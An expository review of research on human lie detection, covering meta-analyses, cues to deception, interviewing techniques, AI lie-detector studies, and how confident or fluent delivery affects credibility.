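*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses truth-default theory to reanalyze Bond and DePaulo's data, paying particular attention to the even split between truths and lies in most experiments. The 54% accuracy rate averages two quite different figures, one for truths and one for lies, so it applies only where half of all statements are lies. Of the 384 groups of judges in the original synthesis, 343 had faced that mix. In an ordinary office or family, people should be right more often than 54% of the time because the people around them are mostly honest, not because they are better at noticing lies. Bond and DePaulo also calculated measures of skill that do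 not depend on how trusting the judges are or how many lies they hear, and these too put people only slightly above chance.

Taking part in a conversation seems to make people trust the speaker more without making them better at detecting lies. In studies where the judge was the person the speaker was talking to, judges believed about 65% of statements, compared with about 56% in studies where they watched the speaker talk to someone else. The two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, but controlled comparisons also found that conversation partners were more trusting than onlookers and no better at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to think of someone they are dealing with as a liar.

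### Professionals and "wizards"

Professionals who hear more lies than most people, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, were no better at spotting lies than laypeople in 19 studies that gave both groups the same recordings. Across all the studies, professionals averaged less than 55% correct. They were somewhat more suspicious, believing 52% of statements, while other participants believed 56%. One reason experience doesn't help more may be that people seldom find out which of their guesses were wrong.

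Average accuracy does not show whether a few people are unusually good at detecting lies, so in 2008 Bond and DePaulo analyzed individual scores. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, their analysis covered 142 studies and 19,801 judges, including many whose work involved detecting lies. Some judges scored much higher than others, but with so many judges, chance alone would produce scores that high. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) summarizes the result as showing that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect deceit.

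This conflicts with the claim by Ekman and the psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan that a very small number of people are "wizards" at detecting lies. Any large search will turn up some high scorers by luck. Suppose that 10,000 people each judge 16 statements and have a 54% chance of being right about each one. About 230 of them will get at least 13 right, a score of 81%, without any special talent. If those 230 take a second test of the same length, only five or six should do as well again. Convincing evidence for wizards would require several rounds of fresh statements, with many more people passing every round than luck predicts. Someone who remembers seeing through three or four liars has even weaker evidence, because nobody recorded the times they were wrong.

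### Which signs listeners use

Psychologists used to explain poor lie detection mainly by saying that people look for the wrong things. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact has no overall relation to lying. Hartwig and Bond realized that this explanation might be wrong, because people may not be influenced by the things they say they look for. They therefore examined which speakers the judges had disbelieved and ignored what the judges said about their methods.

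Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for judgments based on uncertain signs, such as a doctor's guess at a disease from its symptoms. The model compares how strongly each cue correlates with lying and how strongly it correlates with being judged a liar. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. They combined results from 153 sets of speakers on 66 cues, including those already mentioned.

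| Impression or behavior | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seems ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Story is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Seems cooperative | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Says "um" and "ah" | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

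When judges relied on a cue, they were rarely wrong about whether it suggested lying or honesty. For example, they treated a lack of detail as a sign of lying, and liars do give somewhat fewer details. But they treated the cues as much more informative than they are. Across the cues that Hartwig and Bond could compare, the average absolute correlation was 0.25 with being judged a liar and 0.09 with actually lying.

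Hartwig and Bond then divided the accuracy of lie detection into three parts:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict judgments) × (how well the two sets of predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match of 0.93 means that judges combine the cues in nearly the right way, and the 0.63 means that they do so somewhat inconsistently. The lowest figure, 0.36, measures how well the cues predict lying. Judges who used the cues perfectly, with the other two figures at 1, would still reach a correlation of only 0.36. In studies of other kinds of judgment, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. Teaching people which cues to look for should therefore help very little, and training courses have produced small gains or none. Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 by division, assuming that whatever the cues fail to predict about lying is unrelated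 to whatever they fail to predict about judgments. Without that assumption, they estimate a match between 0.73 and 0.86, so weak cues are still the main problem.

If what people say and do doesn't show whether they're lying, replacing the human judge shouldn't make much difference. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash judge people's statements in 12 studies. It did best on truths and lies about feelings towards friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time. The model was small even when it was new. A stronger one might find patterns in people's wording that human judges miss, but only if liars produce such patterns.

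These results suggest that articulate speakers are more likely to be believed, whether or not they are honest. A speaker who seems competent, sounds certain and rarely says "um" shows few of the signs that make listeners suspect a lie. Of the cues Hartwig and Bond examined, apparent competence was the most strongly related to being believed, but it was almost unrelated to telling the truth. Honest people who ramble or lose their thread are more likely to be doubted.

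The evidence that competence is unrelated to honesty is thin, however. It comes from just 90 speakers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. Judges overrated cues by a factor of nearly three on average, so a true correlation of −0.2 would roughly fit the judges' figure of −0.59. Competence might therefore be a weak sign of honesty that listeners exaggerate. Stumbling over words may also be a weak sign of lying. Pauses and "ums" were almost unrelated to lying, but a looser measure of miscellaneous speech errors had a correlation of 0.19 with it, based on 144 speakers. Some judges may also have first decided that a person was lying and then rated the person as incompetent. The correlations can't show which impression came first.

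### Honest-looking people and obvious lies

Levine instead explains the 54% figure by differences between speakers. In experiments published in 2011, he and his colleagues found that people differ greatly in how honest they seem. Listeners believe some people nearly regardless of what they say and regularly doubt others. How honest someone seems depends on a combination of 11 behaviors and impressions, and for most people it has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

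This would explain some of the odd results in small studies. If a researcher happens to film four relaxed people telling the truth and four shifty-looking people lying, the judges will seem good at spotting lies. The same judges will score below chance if the relaxed people are the ones lying.

But if honest-looking people were equally common among liars and truth tellers, judges who relied on demeanor would be right only 50% of the time. To explain the other four percentage points, Levine proposed that a small proportion of people are transparent liars, who usually give themselves away, while everyone else lies well. A simple version of this idea fits the data closely. Suppose that 13% of lies are obvious to everybody and the rest sound exactly like truths. Judges disbelieve 39% of truths, so they would catch the obvious 13% of lies plus 39% of the remaining 87%. That comes to 47%, the same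 figure Bond and DePaulo found.

The fit doesn't show that the obvious lies come from particular people, since anyone might tell a bad lie occasionally. Testing that requires several statements from each speaker. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* reports such a test, with more than 45,000 judgments. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, almost 3,000 people each judged 16 statements. They were right about 51% of the time, believing 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies. Some statements were easier to judge correctly than others, but the analysis did not support the claim that accuracy depends on who is speaking.

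This is a serious problem for the transparent-liar account, at least as a description of a type of person. It also undermines a common everyday inference. A woman who once caught her brother in a clumsy lie may conclude that his lies are easy to spot, and so trust him whenever he seems sincere. But if transparency depends on the message rather than the person, his next lie may be convincing.

The finding counts less against Levine's claims about demeanor. A person who looks honest could be more believable both when lying and when telling the truth. Judges would then be right more often about that person's truths and wrong more often about the lies, with little effect on their overall accuracy. So speakers may well differ in how much people trust them, even if they don't differ in how easily people can detect their lies.

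### Video, sound and text

People who put too much faith in a speaker's manner might judge better if they saw or heard less of it. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Judges were right 53% of the time with sound alone and 54% with sound and picture. Those who read a transcript did about as well as those who could hear the speaker, so what little useful information there is seems to be mostly in the words. Bond and DePaulo also found no support for Ekman and Friesen's expectation that the body gives away more than the face, although few studies tested this directly.

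For *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) recorded 14 people, each describing one real bad experience, such as an accident or a crime, and one invented one. The research assistants knew the speakers, so they could confirm which stories were true. Each of 246 participants then judged eight statements as video, audio or text. Bogaard and colleagues expected the video group to do worst because the pictures would distract them.

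Whether participants watched, heard or read the stories made no significant difference. They recognized 58% of true stories on video, 61% in audio and 59% in text. For false stories, the figures were 37%, 39% and 39%. Overall, they were right slightly less than half the time, and they rated the credibility of both kinds of story at about 6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers were as inclined to believe false stories as viewers were, so the tendency to believe can't depend on an honest face or a pleasant voice. Well-chosen words might be enough to persuade people, or people might start out trusting.

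Bogaard and colleagues also asked participants about 17 features of what people say, such as detail, contradictions and plausibility. Earlier research had found a difference between liars and truth tellers for 10 of these, but the participants as a group recognized only two, coherence and inconsistency. They were wrong about two features that matter for fluent speakers. Sixty percent thought liars correct themselves more often, and 51% thought liars tell less orderly stories. Research shows that people describing something that really happened are more likely to go back to fix a detail or tell things out of order. A speaker who avoids these flaws will sound more honest to most people, but less like someone who is remembering.

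Hartwig and Bond's results are a reason for caution here, because people may not act on the beliefs they report. In this study, participants with more accurate beliefs gave true stories slightly higher credibility ratings but rated false stories no differently. When they had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", their more accurate beliefs made no significant difference.

### Lies that matter

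Critics often object that these experiments study trivial lies. A student who lies about a film for course credit has little to fear, but a murder suspect might be unable to hide guilt or terror. Ekman and Friesen's theory was about lies like the suspect's.

Bond and DePaulo tested in two ways whether judges do better when speakers are motivated to be believed. In 20 studies that varied this motivation, judges did slightly better with the motivated speakers, by 0.17 standard deviations. But across all the studies, accuracy was 53% when speakers had no special motive and 54% when they had one, which is not a significant difference. Researchers have also used statements from murderers and from criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report that detection rates for high-stakes lies were also within a few points of 50%.

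They think higher stakes make honest people look less honest too. In studies with silent video, judges believed 54% of statements from unmotivated speakers but only 47% from motivated ones. The motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Honest speakers may show the anxiety people expect from liars because they fear being disbelieved, and an innocent suspect has good reason to be afraid. Many liars have found some excuse for lying and feel little of the shame people expect.

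The objection still has some force, because an experimenter cannot threaten a volunteer with prison. In *Deception Cues During High-Risk Situations*, Markey, Feeney and colleagues (2022) accept that cues are weak in everyday conversation but argue on theoretical grounds that they should be stronger when the risk is high. They studied emergency calls in which adults reported a homicide. But a dispatcher using such cues would also need to know how innocent callers behave, and someone who has just found a body may well sound incoherent. Even if cues are stronger in these calls, they may not be stronger in a job interview or a sales pitch, where the liar risks only embarrassment.

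Bond and DePaulo are more worried that in nearly all the experiments, judges have to decide on the spot, without knowing what the speaker stands to gain and without being able to gather more information. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. They usually say they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else.

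## Experiments in which the listener can question and check

In a real conversation, a listener can ask a follow-up question, bring up a fact the speaker didn't expect, or check the answer afterwards, while someone judging a recording can't. Some of these advantages help a great deal, but being the person the speaker is talking to doesn't seem to help by itself.

Bond and DePaulo found that conversation partners are more trusting than onlookers but no better at detecting lies. In 11 experiments comparing the two, partners beat chance by 0.29 standard deviations and onlookers by 0.21, a difference small enough to be random variation. Some acquaintance with the speaker helps slightly more. Across 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, against 52% for judges who hadn't. But familiarity also seems to make people a little more trusting.

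Asking questions can also make a listener more trusting. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who hear someone question a speaker are more likely to believe the answer, but are no better at telling whether it is true. A buyer who asks "Are you sure it's never been in an accident?" and hears "Yes" may feel reassured without having learned much. In *Active Deception Detection*, Levine concludes that people detect lies about as well by merely talking to or questioning a speaker as by watching. To do better, he recommends gathering information to check what the speaker says, asking questions that make liars and honest people respond differently, and encouraging admissions.

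### Questions that honest people can answer more easily

Levine and his colleagues have often studied cheating by leaving a participant and a partner alone with a chance to cheat, then having an interviewer ask the participant what happened. The National Communication Association, a US organization for communication scholars, describes a comparison of two follow-up questions. When the interviewer asked "Why should I believe you?", judges were right half the time or less. When the interviewer asked what the partner would say in a separate interview, judges were right 70% of the time. The first question catches honest people off guard, and they look guilty as they struggle to answer. Honest people can easily answer the second, but cheaters have to guess what their partner will say.

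This works only if the participant has a partner who could contradict them and the two have not agreed on a story. The interviewer doesn't have to talk to the partner.

Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, let experts question people more freely. One expert judged all 33 of his interviews correctly. Five others, US federal agents with interrogation experience, conducted 89 interviews lasting 3 to 17 minutes and correctly judged whether the person had cheated in 87 of them (97.8%). Students then judged recordings of the interviews. A group of 136 got 79.1% right for the first expert's interviews, and 34 others got 93.6% right for a sample of 36 of the agents' interviews.

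The students asked no questions and never met the people they were judging, yet they did far better than the 54% accuracy typical of such experiments. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from what the experts' questions brought out, which someone watching later could observe just as well.

These results may not carry over to other conversations. Even a perfect score in 33 interviews is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. All the interviews covered the same kind of short episode, so an interviewer could learn what an honest account sounds like. Some cheaters may also have confessed, since Levine's approach encourages admissions, and recognizing a confession takes no skill. An employer asking about ten years of someone's career has a much harder task.

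### Knowing the situation

A listener who knows the background can also judge whether an answer makes sense. Levine and two colleagues reported in 2010 that people detect lies more accurately when they know the context.

Levine illustrates this with a hypothetical research article that reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies. Anyone can see that this is a poor score, but someone who knows the field will also see that it is three standard deviations below the usual result and that few known mechanisms could push people so far below chance. That is a good reason to look at how the researchers got the figure, though it doesn't prove the article wrong.

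This advantage comes from what listeners know about the situation, not from how the speaker talks. Listeners have the least such knowledge when an articulate stranger explains something unfamiliar. Levine advises interviewers to investigate before interviewing and to ignore how confident or friendly the person seems.

### Letting the speaker commit first

An interviewer who has investigated can then use the evidence strategically. Suppose a laptop has disappeared from an office storeroom, and the door log shows that an employee's key card opened the door at 6:10 p.m. If the manager starts by mentioning the log, a guilty employee can say she went in to get a charger. Instead, the manager first asks her to describe her whole evening. He then asks whether she went anywhere else in the building before leaving, which gives her a chance to mention the storeroom. After that, he reveals what he knows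 a little at a time. If she has said she went straight home at 5:30, she must now contradict the log or change her story. An innocent employee who did fetch a charger would have no reason to leave it out.

*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reviews experiments in which interviewers reveal evidence late and gradually. Typically, some participants commit a mock crime, others do something similar but legal, and all of them then try to convince an interviewer that they are innocent. Guilty participants contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it this way. Two syntheses of this research found effects of 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations, the largest for any method in the review. The higher figure comes from only 16 studies, but several of them used police officers as interviewers.

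Innocent people also contradict the evidence when they forget things or get times wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people do so. A contradiction would then have a likelihood ratio of 6, and should raise the manager's suspicion of one of five equally likely employees from 20% to 60%. That is a good reason to investigate her further, but not to dismiss her. A contradiction is still much stronger evidence than an ordinary listener's impression that someone is lying, which has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

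The conversation is necessary here because it gets the employee to commit to a story. But checking that story against the log is what exposes the lie, and anyone with a transcript and a copy of the log could do that.

### Counting details that someone could check

In the verifiability approach, which Nahari, Vrij and Fisher introduced in 2014, the interviewer asks for an account and counts the details that someone could check. The interviewer doesn't need to know anything in advance. A suspect who says she was on the number 25 bus has offered more to check than one who says she was alone in her kitchen. Liars want to give details because detailed stories sound credible, but they know an investigator might check those details. Nahari and colleagues therefore expected liars to give fewer checkable details than honest people and more uncheckable ones.

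A synthesis of 28 comparisons, cited by Brennen and Magnussen, supported only the first prediction. Honest people gave more checkable details, by 0.49 standard deviations, but liars did not give more uncheckable ones. With this difference, if the counts of checkable details in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best cutoff would classify about 60% of people correctly. In practice, nobody knows where that cutoff should be for a particular person telling a particular story. Most of the studies were also small, and the method's inventors were involved in many of those with the largest effects.

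Levine objects that counting details ignores their content. A liar who has heard of the method could say she took the number 25 bus and hope that nobody asks the bus company for its camera footage. The footage would be stronger evidence than any count, because it would show whether she was on the bus.

### Making it harder to lie

Since teaching people which cues to look for helps so little, Hartwig and Bond saw more promise in making liars and honest people behave more differently. One way is to impose mental load, for example by asking people to tell their story in reverse order. Honest people can draw on their memories, but liars have to keep an invented story consistent while they rearrange it. Interviewers often combine this with unexpected questions and encouragement to say more. In principle, they could use these methods to detect lies from the conversation alone.

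Researchers disagree about how well this approach works. Brennen and Magnussen describe a 2017 synthesis by Vrij, Fisher and Blank, in which it raised accuracy to about 70%. Levine and two colleagues reanalyzed the same data in 2018 and found a much smaller advantage. They argued that the original analysis had mixed different kinds of outcome, made the approach look better by comparing it with unusually poor control groups, and used unreliable data. A 2021 synthesis by Mac Giolla and Luke found that judges were right about 62% of honest people and 50% of liars. Trained judges in the best-controlled studies reached 75%, but there were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

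Brennen and Magnussen suspect that the design of these experiments exaggerates the benefits of training. After hearing a dozen statements, a judge who has learned that lies tend to be shorter will have a good idea of what counts as short in that experiment. A listener in everyday life usually has one statement and nothing to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen suggest analyzing only each judge's first decision to get a fairer estimate of the benefits.

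The words themselves may also be weaker evidence than individual studies suggest. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) synthesized studies of three newer cues in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*. The most useful cue was complications, such as not finding a friend at first because he was waiting at a different entrance, which honest people mentioned more often by 0.51 to 0.62 standard deviations. Liars gave more details that anyone could have guessed and more excuses for not saying much. But the same research team had introduced the cues and published the studies in the synthesis.

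Later results were mixed. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* (Deeb, Vrij and Evans, 2023) describes an Italian study in which complications distinguished true stories from completely invented ones, but not from true stories with a lie embedded in them. A liar who went on a real trip and changes only a companion's name can describe all the trip's complications. In two other experiments, which used unexpected questions, sketches and timelines, participants' answers differed by culture but not by whether they were lying.

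### AI as a judge of human lies

The language model that Markowitz and Levine tested performed poorly, even though a computer can examine every word of a statement and has no social reason to avoid accusing someone. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that in one of the 12 studies the model identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. When people talked about their friends, however, it judged 71.7% of statements to be true. Its judgments seem to have depended more on the setting than on whether the speaker was lying.

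The model recognized 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths, which gives an overall accuracy of about 53% when the two are equally common, close to the human average. If only 10% of the statements were lies, accuracy would fall to 26%, because the model would wrongly accuse most of the honest people. The model's accuracy was similarly low, at 15.9%, when Markowitz and Levine used a realistic share of lies with interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. The studies had more than 19,000 AI "participants", but these were all the same model with different assigned personas, so they don't provide the independent judgments that 19,000 people would.

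Programs trained specifically to detect lies have done better. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of interview transcripts in which the best program was right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for laypeople and 59% for experts. The interviewers had asked unexpected questions, which may have made lying harder. Such programs often do worse on new kinds of statement.

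Having a human check a program's verdicts can cancel the program's advantage. In a 2021 study by Kleinberg and Verschuere, a program correctly classified 69% of written statements about people's plans for the coming week. When people could adjust or overrule its verdicts, accuracy fell to about chance.

Loconte and colleagues tested when people reject such verdicts. Each of their 373 participants read ten statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines, along with verdicts that supposedly came from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that they were right either 54% or 89% of the time, and told participants which. Participants rated the statements on the same scale as the AI, from certainly a lie to certainly true. When the AI called a statement a lie, participants rated it an average of 19 points out of 100 more truthful than the AI had. When the AI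 called a statement true, they rated it an average of only 5 points less truthful. The more confidently the AI called a statement a lie, the further participants' ratings were from the AI's.

This made the judgments worse when participants used the better detector. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen truth gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. This was 0.90 for the detector alone and 0.76 for the participants who used it. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) incorrectly gives these figures as percentages of correct judgments. Participants who used the weaker detector did about as well as that detector alone.

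Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and are reluctant to accuse anyone. But participants may have rejected confident accusations simply because they gave the AI too little weight, without objecting to its confidence. If someone ignored the AI and rated every statement as probably true, their ratings would also be further from its more confident accusations. Participants didn't ignore it entirely, since those with the better detector did much better than the others.

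Outside the experiment, it could be right to doubt these accusations. Half of the statements in the study were lies. If only 10% had been lies, and the detector had been right about 89% of both lies and truths, 53% of its accusations would have been false. People may also be less cautious when they ask for an AI's opinion. Loconte and colleagues cite an experiment by von Schenk and others in which people who chose to see an algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown it automatically.

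## Experiments that change how something is said but not what is said

The experiments on lie detection found that listeners tend to believe people who seem competent and sound certain, but those correlations can't show why. A confident manner might make a claim more believable, or confident people might have better things to say. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving every speaker the same script and randomly assigning listeners to hear it read confidently or haltingly. The script is equally true either way, so if listeners who hear the confident reading believe more of it, the delivery must be the reason.

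This method measures how much a speaker's manner sways listeners, which may differ from how much it should. When an experimenter decides who sounds sure, sounding sure is not evidence of knowing more (its likelihood ratio is 1), but listeners can't know this. Outside the laboratory, people often sound sure because they have good evidence, so it may be reasonable for listeners to rely on how sure someone sounds.

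### When the confident partner knows more

In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested how well confidence signals knowledge between people who want the same thing. They varied what the speakers knew and let them choose their own words, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of how something is said.

In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a criminal out of nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture, like those police make from a witness's description, and could not see their partner's. On the key trials, one student's picture closely resembled one of the faces, and the other's didn't resemble any of them much. The partners could talk for two minutes before each wrote down an answer. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the right face, 20 pence if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed, so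 they had good reason to work out whose picture was better and no reason to bluff.

In a pilot study, people working alone chose the right face 7% of the time with a poor picture and 73% of the time with a good one. After talking to a partner, students with a poor picture were right 60% of the time and students with a good one 66%. Talking helped the less informed partner a lot and slightly hurt the better informed one, who sometimes gave up a correct answer. In one exchange, a student claimed to be 75% to 80% sure, and the much less confident partner gave in at once.

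The faces gave students a lot to discuss, such as ears and hairlines, so Pulford and colleagues next used a task that gave them less to discuss. Another 41 pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. They agreed on the right answer in 86% of trials and on the wrong one in 8%. Pilot results suggested that two people choosing separately would have earned about 20 pence each per trial. The pairs earned about 36 pence, close to the 38 they would have earned if the partner with worse evidence had always copied the other.

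In the third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others used instant messaging. Pulford and colleagues expected the face-to-face pairs to do better because they could see and hear each other, but there was no significant difference. Listeners can evidently pick up confidence from text alone, which matters for written advice, including a chatbot's. Timing was one sign they could use, since the partner with better evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of trials and the other partner in 27%. Suggesting an answer first therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 as a sign of better evidence, which is far better than most cues to lying.

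Answering first could also mislead, though, because students who often did so were more persuasive even when their evidence was weak. Students with more dominant personalities were also more persuasive when their evidence was weak. Someone who habitually answers first tends to win arguments without knowing more, and may not realize it.

Following a more confident partner makes sense if both people want the same outcome, their confidence reflects their evidence, and the evidence is hard to put into words. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car is good for another five years. The dealer may know more than the customer, but has a reason to sound sure whether or not the car is good. Confidence can also mislead among friends, because some people feel surer than others on the same evidence. When the evidence can be put into words, a listener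 does better to ask for it than to rely on the speaker's confidence.

### What a confident voice adds

In *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019), 24 people read the same positive review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade a listener to buy it. Then 713 other people each heard one of the recordings and rated the television on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.17 after a persuasive reading and 5.01 after a normal one. The effect was small. A randomly chosen listener who heard a persuasive reading would rate the television higher than one who heard a normal reading only about 54% of the time. A second experiment, with 1,104 listeners, found an effect of about the same size.

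Warning listeners did not make a persuasive voice less effective. Some listeners read beforehand that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. In the second experiment, some speakers announced that they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. Both disclosures made people like the television less, but a persuasive voice still raised their ratings by about as much as it did without a disclosure.

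The final experiment also measured sincerity. Each of 1,313 people heard one of two speakers recommend a task, and then chose between that task and another. After a normal reading, 76% chose the recommended task, compared with 81% after a persuasive one. Listeners who heard the persuasive reading were more likely to think the speaker was trying to influence them, but they also rated the speaker as more sincere, at 5.61 out of 7 compared with 5.10. Each speaker gave both readings, using the same words about the same task, so they can hardly have been more sincere in the persuasive one. Van Zant and Berger had expected only that a persuasive voice would not make speakers seem less sincere. The size of the effect is uncertain because it comes from just two speakers.

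Louder speech and more variation in loudness made speakers sound confident. Listeners seem to have reasoned that anyone who sounded so confident must really like the task. Persuasive readers also seemed more competent and likable, but those impressions did not explain the listeners' choices. Van Zant and Berger suggest that people are reluctant to treat a confident voice as a ploy because they think the voice is spontaneous and hard to control. Yet speakers in two of the experiments said they had deliberately tried to convey more confidence when they wanted to persuade.

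Talking fast has a longer-standing reputation for being persuasive. In 1976, Norman Miller and his colleagues reported that people found a message more convincing when the speaker delivered it quickly. But Van Zant and Berger detected no effect of speed on listeners' attitudes in their first three experiments, once they accounted for loudness and other features. Speed can also help only up to a point, because people find it hard to think about a very fast message. Very fast speech might therefore suit a speaker with bad arguments better than one with good arguments, who needs the audience to follow them.

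### Sounding sure and sounding honest

The listeners who heard a confident voice as a sincere one may have been responding to a more general overlap between what sounds certain and what sounds honest. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, studied this overlap with made-up words, which have no content to believe or doubt. They used software to vary the pitch, loudness and timing of each recording at random. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of recordings, each pair containing the same word in the same voice, and chose the one that sounded more certain. In another session, a week earlier or later, they heard the same pairs and chose the one that sounded more dishonest. By comparing the chosen recordings with the rejected ones, Goupil and colleagues could work out which features of the voice the listeners were responding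 to, even if the listeners couldn't have described them.

The two judgments depended on nearly the same pattern of sound. A voice seemed both more certain and more honest if its pitch fell at the end of the word, if it was louder at the beginning, and if it spoke quickly and evenly. Listeners treated the same recording as both certain and honest, or as both uncertain and dishonest, in 61% of pairs. That is not far below the most one could expect, because when Goupil and colleagues repeated some pairs within a session, listeners gave the same answer only 66% to 70% of the time. English and Spanish speakers who knew no French heard certainty in the same recordings, which suggests people don't learn the pattern from a particular language.

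Goupil and colleagues think this pattern reflects mental effort. People who are unsure have to work harder to answer, and liars may have to as well, so both could sound strained. But nobody in the experiment was lying, so the results show which voices people judge to be honest, not whether honest people sound that way. If listeners judge certainty and honesty from the same impression, they will be unfair to honest speakers who are unsure of their facts and too generous to liars who have rehearsed.

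Suspicion can lead some listeners to stop hearing a confident voice as honest. In a second experiment, 20 people believed that the voices belonged to poker players who might be bluffing. Eight still heard the uncertain-sounding voices as dishonest, but seven distrusted the confident ones, apparently because they expected bluffers to sound sure of themselves. The other five showed no clear preference. Among 20 different people who judged certainty instead, 17 interpreted the voices in the usual way and none reversed it.

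### Polished lectures

A well-known demonstration of the effect of polished delivery has a weak design. In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to mental health professionals and educators as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", supposedly an expert on applying mathematics to human behavior. The actor knew nothing about the topic and filled the lecture with double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, all delivered warmly and confidently. Most of the 55 people who saw it, live or on film, rated it favorably.

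Naftulin and his colleagues had no comparison group. Nobody heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker, or a sound lecture from an equally charming one. The audience may have been impressed by the delivery, the fake credentials or a subject they didn't expect to understand, or they may just have been polite. Later experimenters varied delivery and content separately. In a 1982 review of this work, Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry concluded that an expressive delivery raised students' ratings of a lecturer substantially but their test scores only slightly. Adding content had a large effect on test scores and a small one on ratings.

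Shana Carpenter and her colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment in 2013. Students watched one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which an instructor used the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read haltingly from them. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount when tested a few minutes later.

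Carpenter and her colleagues later found much the same with longer lectures. A smooth delivery made students more confident that they had learned the material, but did not reliably improve their scores. The students were misjudging their own knowledge, which is a different mistake from trusting the speaker too much. Someone who leaves a conversation feeling that everything is clear may be making the same mistake, and could find out by trying to explain the subject to somebody else. These experiments don't rule out an effect of delivery on learning, since students might stop attending if the lectures were halting for a whole term.

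### Hesitation and verbal ability

Even a few hesitations can make someone seem less knowledgeable. Ozer, Eskenazi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, showed people videos of speakers giving directions. Viewers thought the fluent speakers knew the way better than those who said "um", repeated themselves or corrected a word. The hesitant speakers may really have been less sure of the route, so in a second study an actress recorded the same directions with and without scripted hesitations. The result was the same. Hand gestures made no difference in either study. Dolan (2025), in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies*, points out that the clips contained only two or three sentences, perhaps too few for gestures to make an impression. The studies were also small, with 42 and 43 participants.

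The viewers had some basis for their judgments. Yilmaz et al., in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, cite earlier findings that people say "um" and "uh" when they are unsure of an answer. But a study described in the Cognitive Science Society's *Why does a speech pause make us doubt* found that hesitations signaled uncertainty regardless of how well people did, so a hesitant speaker may still be right. Corrections are an especially poor reason to doubt someone. A speaker who changes "left" to "right" has caught an error, which helps the listener.

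Verbal skill carries some information about intelligence, so people have some reason to think an articulate person is probably bright. Vocabulary is one of the parts of standard intelligence tests that best predict the overall score. In 1993, Peter Borkenau and Anette Liebler found that strangers could judge people's measured intelligence better than chance from a short video with sound.

But it is easy to read too much into how articulate someone sounds. Suppose that how articulate people sound has a correlation of 0.3 with their intelligence. If both follow bell curves, the more articulate of two people picked at random will be the more intelligent one about 60% of the time. In a job interview or a meeting, the figure may well be lower, because the people there have usually been selected in some way and differ less from one another. Listeners also usually want to know whether the speaker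 understands the subject and is being honest about it, and intelligence is only loosely related to that.

### Ease of processing and repeated claims

One explanation for the appeal of polished speech is that people treat processing fluency, the ease of taking in a message, as a clue to its truth. This clue can be useful, since a familiar and coherent statement is often easier to process than a false one that conflicts with what the listener knows. But clear print or a catchy rhythm can also make a message easier to process, whether or not it is true, and people may not notice the source of that ease.

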